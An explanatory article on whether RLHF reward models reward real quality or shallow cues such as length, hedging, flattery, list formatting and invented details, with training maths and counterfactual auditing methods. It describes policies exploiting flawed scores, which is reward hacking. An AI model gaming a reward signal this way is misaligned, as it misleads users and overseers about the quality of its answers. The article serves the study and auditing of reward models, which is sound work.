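# Do reward models learn human values or shallow heuristics? Testing them by probing and intervention

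## How a reward model turns human comparisons into a score

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Developers train it on human comparisons of AI responses so that the preferred response gets the higher score. They then use the scores to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to models that summarise text. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to train language models to follow many kinds of instructions.

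The reward model stands in for human judgement because people cannot grade every answer a chatbot produces in training. How well it does this depends on what affects its score. A high score may reflect accuracy and usefulness, but it may also reflect length, a confident tone or tidy formatting if answers with those features tended to win the comparisons. Checking which it is requires some knowledge of how the model produces the score.

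### From a rater's choice to a preference pair

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work follows. The researchers first trained GPT-3, a pretrained language model, to imitate responses that people had written. For each prompt, one of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It does not record why the rater preferred the chosen response, and it usually does not record how strongly.

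These labels are noisy. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The labels also depend on the instructions. The contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model therefore learns to predict the choices of particular people following particular instructions.

Increasingly, language models make the choices instead of people. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol, using search engines to check factual claims and running code to see whether it worked. Language models labelled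 more pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. In the last stage, which supplied most of the data, language models and earlier reward models did all the labelling and filtering.

How people made the comparisons still mattered a good deal. In a small experiment on one round of this process, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the resulting reward model by 0.4 points on a benchmark average. Annotators who followed the full protocol improved it by 3.2 points, although both groups produced the same kind of label, marking one response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

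### The reward head

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, called the base model, and changing its last layer.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms the result, and both steps add their outputs to the numbers in the list. The list at a given layer and text position is called an activation. The eight-billion-parameter reward models studied in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) have 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

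At the top of an ordinary language model sits the vocabulary output layer. It turns the last activation into one value for every token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and those values become the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and put a reward head in its place, which produces a single value:

r = w·h + b

Here r is the score, and h is the activation after the last layer at the final token of the response, the only position where the activation can depend on the entire prompt and response. The weight vector w is a list of the same length as h, and the bias b is a single number. Training sets both. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results.

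Suppose activations had three entries instead of 4,096, with w = (1.5, 0.5, 2) and b = 1. Response A produces h = (1, 0, 0.5) and scores 1.5 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3.5. Response B produces h = (2, −1, 0.5) and scores 3 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5. Both scores include b, so it cancels when they are subtracted, and the gap is w·(h_B − h_A) = 1. What the network computes about the two responses affects their ranking only to the extent that it moves h along the direction of w.

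This makes a reward model easier to analyze than a chatbot in some respects, since it has one output to explain and one fixed direction, w, to measure against. Researchers can fit a probe, a simple function that estimates a property such as length from the activations, and compare its direction with w. Because every attention and feed-forward step adds to the same running list, Nadaf can also split the score into a sum of contributions, one per step (treating a final rescaling of the activation as part of w). However, removing a step may change the score by a different amount than its contribution, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones.

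### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

A new reward head gives meaningless scores. Training makes them agree with the preference pairs, and for that it needs a rule that connects two scores with a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

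With scores of 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater prefers B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the rater chose B, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose A, which the model had given a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training computes the loss over many pairs and lowers the average by adjusting the weights in small steps, normally throughout the network and not just in the head. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

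| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Push on the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 103.5 and 104.5 would fit the rater's choice exactly as well as 3.5 and 4.5, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a 4.5 from another reward model. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts.

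The loss also doesn't depend on why raters preferred a response. If they chose the longer response in most pairs, the network can lower its loss by scoring long responses higher, even if no rater cared about length. Scores based on a careful analysis of the content would also lower the loss, but the training procedure has no term that favours them.

### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues needed no human labels at this stage, only about 31,000 prompts. Left unchecked, the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the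 starting model. Leaving out a further term that some versions add, the policy is trying to maximise

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that setting a gain of one point in score, the gap between responses A and B, pays for a log ratio of 20. A response of 200 tokens reaches 20 if each token becomes about 10% more probable than it was. The penalty restrains wild departures, but it leaves plenty of room for a steady shift in style, which is one reason why a flaw in the score can matter so much once a policy optimises against it.

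In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model's weights. Developers also use this method to filter training data. They sample several responses per prompt and train on those with the highest scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Apple Intelligence among the systems whose developers did this.

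Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same pairs without a separate reward model, by making chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less so. The change in a response's log-probability between the starting model and the trained one acts as an implicit reward (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*).

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned score with a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks do not capture most of what people want from an answer, and developers still use reward models for those qualities.

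### The benchmark and the models

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is a common yardstick for reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most of the test the reward model scores four responses to a prompt, only one of them right, and passes if the right one comes out on top. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of the six domains work this way:

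- factuality (475 prompts), where the wrong responses contain factual errors, often subtle ones;
- precise instruction following (160), with constraints such as avoiding the letter "u";
- mathematics (183);
- safety (450), which tests whether the reward model favours complying or refusing in the right places;
- focus (495), where the wrong responses drift off the question.

The remaining domain, ties (102), has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

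The benchmark predicts some uses of a reward model better than others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on a set of standard tasks, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. The score was less predictive when the reward models were used to train policies with PPO. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top-scoring ones produced poor policies because the reward model and the policy came from different base models. The score also measures only how often a reward model picks the right answer, not which features of the response led to that choice.

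Much of the research on shallow scoring uses a few open-weight reward models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Skywork AI's models appear most often. Its older Llama-based model, version 0.2, learned from 80,000 pairs and was the most downloaded of the five reward models examined in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The eight Skywork-V2 models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained them on their 26 million pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that one of these models still ranked first on RewardBench 2. They tested three of them because comparing models with the same training data but different base models shows how much the base model contributes.

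AllenAI's Llama-based model came out of the work on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for that work, varying the data, base models and settings.

For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues instead froze an existing reward model and added a layer with 19 outputs, each fitted to ratings on one objective, such as helpfulness, correctness, honesty, verbosity, safety or code readability. Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each to cancel the correlation. A small second network weights the objectives according to the prompt, so that safety can count for more when a request looks dangerous. ArmoRM therefore has no single weight vector w, and Nadaf uses the average of the 19 outputs' weight vectors.

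The oldest of the group is OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023). OpenAssistant built it on DeBERTa, a comparatively small network for analysing text rather than writing it, and trained it on four public datasets, including comparisons of summaries and of chatbot dialogues. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the documentation of a smaller model of the same type, lists the OpenAssistant model's official RewardBench 2 score as 32.0, not far above guessing.

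| Reward model | Base model | Training data | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80,000 pairs | 71.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26 million pairs | 84.1 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | Qwen3 8B | the same 26 million | 78.2 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | the same 26 million | 61.3 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | drawn from sets of 270,000 and 80,000 pairs | 72.8 |
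| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | ratings on 19 objectives, then pairs | 66.5 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 large (0.4B) | four public datasets | 32.0 |

Large laboratories mostly don't give outsiders access to the reward models they train for their own products. In *RewardBench*, which introduced the first version of the benchmark, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) called the technologies used for alignment "opaque" and found few open resources for studying reward models. Many more open models have been released since then, but those in the table have at most eight billion parameters, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a laboratory's private model shares their faults.

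## What would count as learning a shallow heuristic

A cue is an identifiable feature of a response, such as its length, a hedge or bold type. A reward model has learned a shallow heuristic if its score depends on a cue even among responses of equal quality. To apply this definition, an auditor has to show that the score depends on the cue and say what makes two responses equal in quality, which is often the harder part.

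### Why training rewards a cue

Suppose raters chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, and take a reward model that can measure only which response is longer. It gives the longer response a lead of g points. Its average loss is

average loss = −0.7 log σ(g) − 0.3 log σ(−g)

where σ(g) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater picks a response with a lead of g points. With no lead the loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing. The lowest possible loss, 0.611, comes at a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, where σ(g) equals 0.7. The model then agrees with the raters on 70% of pairs without using anything in the text.

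Real reward models process the content too, but this does not remove the incentive to reward length. Suppose instead that raters care only about quality and always pick the better response, which happens to be the longer one in 70% of pairs. The reward model's estimate of quality identifies the better response 80% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with length. The scoring rule with the lowest loss adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, to the response with the higher estimated quality, but it still adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, to the longer one.

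| Accuracy of the quality estimate | Points for the response it favours | Points for the longer response | Winner when the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.85 | the longer response, by 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.85 | the response the estimate favours, by 0.5 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.85 | the response the estimate favours, by 2.1 |

The points for length stay the same however good the estimate gets, unless it is perfect. They are correct for predicting these raters, but they become a fault when responses get longer without getting better, which training a policy on the score encourages.

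### A reward based on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's benefit could be reproduced by rewarding length alone. They trained policies with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human ratings), Stack (technical questions with upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-generated preferences). Then they replaced the learned reward with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L of 120 to 250 tokens. They also sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. Language models simulating human raters compared the responses from each method with the starting model's ordinary responses.

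| Dataset | Pairs where the longer response won | Correlation of learned reward with length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The simulated raters may favour length, but that cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses was on average longer than what the length-only policy wrote, yet won less often. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the policy gained length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

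The correlations are also higher than the data suggest. If the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, a model that scores by length alone minimises its loss by giving the longer response a lead of only 0.23 points, and this lowers the loss by less than 0.01. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A cue can therefore dominate a score because it is easy to learn, even if raters favour it only slightly.

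These experiments used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, and later studies have not always found the same pattern. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that policies exploit length only with some combinations of model and data. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, penalise long answers instead.

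### Three claims about a cue

Saying that a reward model "has a length bias" can mean that its score changes with length, that its activations represent length, or that its score causally depends on that representation, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that the score changes with a cue, it isn't enough to compare the average scores of responses with and without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of test data in which negative responses also contain more typos. The gap in average score between positive and negative responses then includes the effect of the typos, and a reward model that ignores sentiment can appear to respond to it strongly. They propose measuring the average treatment effect instead:

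effect = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

Here y₁ and y₀ are the same response to prompt x with and without the cue. Real data contain only one of the two, so the auditor has to write the other, changing as little as possible besides the cue. The two versions form a counterfactual pair.

Evidence that a model represents a cue usually comes from a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses philosophical criteria for representation from Harding (2023), which require that a system use the information as well as carry it.

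*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that information a probe can read from a model's activations may have little effect on the model's output. The paper tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A probe could tell from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information just before the word-prediction layer barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could read with 90% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so part of the damage came from deleting so much. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. BERT is not a reward model,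 and it may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but any network can carry information without using it.

To show that the score causally depends on a representation, a researcher has to change the activations and measure how the score changes. Calculating how much a component adds to the score doesn't show this. In one preference pair that Nadaf examined in Skywork v0.2, the last feed-forward step contributed more than any other component, 5.6 points, to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Yet replacing its output on the chosen response with its output on the rejected one hardly changed the score. The same swap at the first feed-forward step moved the score by 30 points. Nadaf compared the two measures on only three pairs per model, so the numbers are rough, but the contributions were never a good predictor of the effects of swapping.

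Some of the three claims can also be true without the others in less obvious ways. A score might rise with length because the network represents the number of separate points in a response rather than its length. Or a representation of length might affect the score along two routes that cancel, so that changing a response's length leaves the score unchanged. The relevant evidence that a reward model has learned a shallow heuristic is that its score changes with the cue while quality stays fixed. Evidence about representations matters more for repair, since an auditor who wants to delete a cue from the activations has to know where it affects the score.

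### When a cue is part of quality

Long answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits response quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as consistency and lack of toxicity and does not depend on length, while information mass generally increases with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it. Similarly, agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is correct, and a numbered list helps in a how-to guide.

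Bu and colleagues argue that treating length the same way for every prompt does harm. On WebGPT data, their ordinary reward model agreed with raters on 62% of pairs. Two standard methods of removing the length correlation lowered agreement to 59% and 58%. On pairs where raters preferred the longer response, the error rate rose from 19% to about 45%. Their method, which learns from the prompt how much length should count, reached 63% agreement with almost no overall correlation between score and length.

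The rise in errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model that stops favouring length will almost automatically get more of those pairs wrong, whatever the raters' reasons were. The drop in overall accuracy has a similar problem, because the test labels come from the same kind of rater as the training labels. If length alone sometimes swayed those raters, a reward model that correctly ignores length will disagree with them and lose accuracy. Still, the success of the prompt-dependent method suggests that some of the correlation reflects what people want in responses to particular prompts.

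Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature of a response spurious if the response's expected true quality does not depend on that feature, given the prompt and all the response's other features. They point out that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are spurious, because many different reward functions explain the same choices. More data of the same kind would not solve this problem, so an auditor needs a standard from outside the data.

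### Four possible standards

The simplest standard is neutrality, which requires that changing the cue never change the score. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) comes close to this standard, since it aims for a reward model that scores content independently of verbosity. The researchers train the model on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. Neutrality is easy to test, but it counts even legitimate uses of a cue as faults.

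Fein and colleagues ask for neutrality only when correctness is held fixed, and explicitly reject requiring it in all cases. On school mathematics problems, making a correct answer wordier should not cause it to score below an incorrect one. For hedging, a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged incorrect one and then a direct incorrect one. For agreement, they look only at questions that the reward model gets right unaided. On these, it should always side with a correct user and never with a mistaken one.

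This standard gives clear results only where someone can check the answer, and correctness is only one part of quality. It also needs a second test, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would show no bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test that changes the final answer of a mathematics solution from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and checks whether the score moves in the expected direction.

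For open-ended questions, an auditor can use a stronger model's judgement. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score but a frontier language model prefers the version without it more often than not. They used a model as judge because human judgement is expensive, and they checked the final list by hand. This method misses any fault that the judge and the reward model share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that three leading models of the time preferred flattering responses in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred them in about half.

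The remaining standard is considered human judgement, meaning what people would endorse after reflection rather than what they pick at a glance. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, the things people want to want. In its test, a fictional user repeatedly chooses options that combine a value with a superficial trait. For example, the user might prefer options that avoid harm and use formal language over options that pursue justice and use informal language. The pairing then switches, and a language model has to predict the user's next choice. On average, the nine models tested followed the value only 30% of the time. They were chatbots learning from examples in a prompt, so the result does not directly apply to reward models, but the same design could be used to test them.

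Considered judgement is closest to what most people mean by human values, but it is also the slowest to collect and the most open to dispute. An auditor can use correctness where answers can be checked, a stronger model to screen large numbers of open-ended cases, and careful human review for the cases that matter most.

### Copied biases and added errors

A reward model can favour a cue because its raters did, or because training exaggerated a weak pattern in their choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues separated these two explanations by comparing reward models with people on the same counterfactual pairs. They tested five cues on four reward models trained on Skywork's version 0.2 data. For each cue, they took the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs.

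List formatting looks like a copied bias, since raters had chosen the response with a list in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one had it, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the edited pairs. Jargon looks like an added error, because raters had chosen the response with more jargon just 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with people on the edited pairs more often than they agreed. Averaged over all five cues, the correlation between a cue's presence and the choice of response was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. However, the people who judged the edited pairs were not the raters who labelled the training data, and jargon may stand out more when two responses differ in little else.

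A reward model that matches people on average doesn't necessarily copy their judgments. The reward models picked the flattering response about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen by coin flip.

A reward model may favor a cue because its raters did or because it made an error of its own, and the difference affects both who is at fault and how to fix the problem. If the model copied its raters, retraining it on more of their choices will not help, and developers need different raters or better instructions. Adding training pairs in which the cue appears in the rejected response may correct an error that the model introduced.

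### Why benchmark accuracy cannot settle the question

A reward model can score as well on a benchmark by relying on a cue that happens to accompany right answers as it would by understanding them. And if a cue rarely decides the outcome, relying on it barely affects the score. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with length from the activations of five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing a direction associated with hedging left accuracy at 70.1%, although both changes substantially reduced the biases they targeted.

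Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects what a policy learns. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The benchmark's responses also differ from those a policy will write after training. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no measure computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a repair removed a bias, shifted reliance to another cue or overcorrected, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. In their proof, the test results stay the same while the starting policy varies, yet the trained policies differ.

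### The case for a good enough proxy

A developer might reply that a reward model is only a tool for producing better responses, so as long as good responses get high scores, it doesn't matter whether the scores depend on the qualities people value. Malik and colleagues could predict the quality of best-of-N picks well from benchmark scores alone. Even the length-only reward produced policies that won more often than the model they started from.

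But the length-only experiment also exposes a weakness in this argument. On WebGPT, training with the learned reward raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230 and achieved a 58% win rate. Training with the length-only reward achieved 56% with an average of 118 tokens. The researchers had included a target length in the length-only formula, but nobody had set such a limit for the learned reward.

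A proxy can also fail when circumstances change. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing family doctors because they take time to explain treatments. An assistant that has learned to recommend family doctors will do well until the user needs a specialist. The proxy argument is strongest when developers use the score to choose among a few ordinary responses similar to the training data. It weakens as they train a policy harder against the score, because the policy moves towards responses where nobody has checked that the cue still correlates with quality.

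## Testing a suspected heuristic by editing the response

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours a cue can have a language model write each of a set of responses with and without the cue, then score both versions with the reward model and average the difference. The test needs only the scores, so it also works on a reward model whose parameters are private, provided its owner lets outsiders query it. The main difficulty is changing the cue without changing anything else in the text.

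### Bias strength and judge win rate

Wang and colleagues, who built the automatic search for reward model biases, define two numbers for a cue A. The first is its bias strength:

R(A) = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

The first number, R(A), is the average treatment effect from the previous section, where y₁ has the cue and y₀ lacks it. The second is the judge win rate, J(A). A frontier language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments, compares the same two versions. Each pair scores 1 if the judge prefers the version with the cue, 0 if it prefers the version without, and 0.5 for a tie. J(A) is the average score over all pairs. The cue is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

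Suppose the cue is an invented quotation from an official, and the auditor tests it on four prompts:

| Prompt | Score with quotation | Score without | Difference | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | | R(A) = 0.875 | J(A) = 0.375 |

The quotation counts as a bias even though it raised the score in only two of the four pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure how often the score rises and call this skew. Here the skew is 50%, which looks like no preference. It helps to report both measures, because a few large differences can produce a high R(A) and many tiny ones can produce a high skew.

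R(A) is also measured in the reward model's own points. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between right and wrong responses of 10.7 points for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B and 2.8 points for AllenAI's Llama model. So a bias strength of one point is about a tenth of the average gap for the Skywork model and more than a third of it for the AllenAI model.

In one test, Wang and colleagues used questions about plausible events that never happened. The rewriter added specific false details to the answers, and Skywork-V2 Llama 8B scored the edited answers 2.52 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead implies a 93% chance that a rater prefers the edited answer. The edited answers had a judge win rate of 0.156.

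The choice of prompts affects the result. The same researchers tested seven formatting cues on 512 prompts from many sources, and the reward model favoured only bold type. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An average over mixed prompts can therefore hide a preference that appears in one kind of conversation, so an auditor needs to test the reward model on the kinds of prompt developers will use it for.

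### What else a rewrite changes

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length cue with a ten-word sentence listing three benefits of regular exercise and a 41-word version of it. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, replaces "stress" with "cortisol levels associated with stress", and says people "may experience" the benefits. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, the cause could be the length, the extra advice, the technical vocabulary or the hedge.

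Wang and colleagues took several precautions against this problem. They told the rewriter to make minimal edits, keep the length and tone similar, and leave any existing mistakes alone. They used three rewriting models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and accepted a bias only if the evidence held for at least two of them. They also checked the pairs and found that, for 16 of 17 cues, more than 90% of the rewritten responses contained the cue. A language model given only the two versions could usually name the cue that separated them, and another rated most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else.

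Using several rewriters reduces the influence of any one rewriter's habits, but it can't remove a change that every rewriter has to make. One of the cues was a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. In one of the published pairs, the original response to a conspiracy theorist is "I can't help with that." Adding the suggestion takes it from five words to 18. Any rewriter adding it would also make the response longer and more helpful than a bare refusal. To separate the effect of length from the others, an auditor could add an unrelated sentence of the same length and see whether the score rises as much.

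### Rewriting twice

Rewriters also leave traces that have nothing to do with the cue. GPT-4o, for example, corrects spelling mistakes even when the instructions tell it to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues remove this effect by rewriting each response twice. If the original y has the cue, the first rewrite y′ removes it and the second rewrite y″ puts it back. The auditor then ignores the original and computes

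effect = r(x, y″) − r(x, y′)

If the original lacks the cue, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the second rewrite's score is subtracted from the first's. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any unrelated changes it tends to make should affect both scores and cancel.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a cue that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite restored "It", kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews,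 the false effect grew with the number of typos when the researchers used a single rewrite or compared average scores, but stayed close to zero when they compared two rewrites.

The correction also matters for real cues such as length. On several leading reward models of the time, simple comparisons of average scores gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how it was measured. One of the models had been trained to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. Its improvement on length was smaller when measured by the double rewrite than by the simple comparison.

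The double-rewrite method provably gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the cue. Second, those changes must change the score by the same amount whether or not the cue is present. The first assumption is plausible for spelling corrections but doubtful for length, because a rewriter tends to add facts when it lengthens a response and drop them when it shortens one. Rewriting twice removes the effect of the rewriter's general habits, but the two versions still differ in these facts.

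Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use. Wang and colleagues still saved money by rewriting each response only once and comparing the rewrite with the original, reasoning that the originals rarely contained the cue. Their results therefore depend on the rewriters having followed the instruction not to correct mistakes.

### Length in five reward models

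Fein and colleagues ran a broader set of behavioural tests on five reward models, mostly using questions with a known answer. For several cues they used fixed sentence templates, which avoids the rewriter's habits.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a mistaken user | Sides with a correct user |
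|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |

For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B attempted each school mathematics problem in a set 100 times. The researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model without a length bias should have the same accuracy for both versions of the correct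 solution.

The old DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. When the correct solution was longer, the model chose it 84% of the time, apparently because of its length. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was made wordier. AllenAI's model lost 25 percentage points, and the others lost between 7 and 14. Some of this penalty may be deserved, because an eight-billion-parameter model may introduce errors or confusing steps when it triples the length of a solution.

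A simple correlation would have given the opposite impression. On RewardBench 2, the scores of all five models rise with response length, with rank correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts may lead to responses that are both longer and higher-scoring. Fein and colleagues used a different set of prompts and compared 64 responses to the same prompt, and the average size of the correlation was only 0.10.

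The penalty for long answers may also be specific to mathematics. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports that ordinary reward models trained on mathematics pairs gave lower scores to longer solutions. That result is a correlation too, and harder problems may produce both longer solutions and lower scores.

### Hedges and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Hedging only the correct answer lowered accuracy, meaning how often the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

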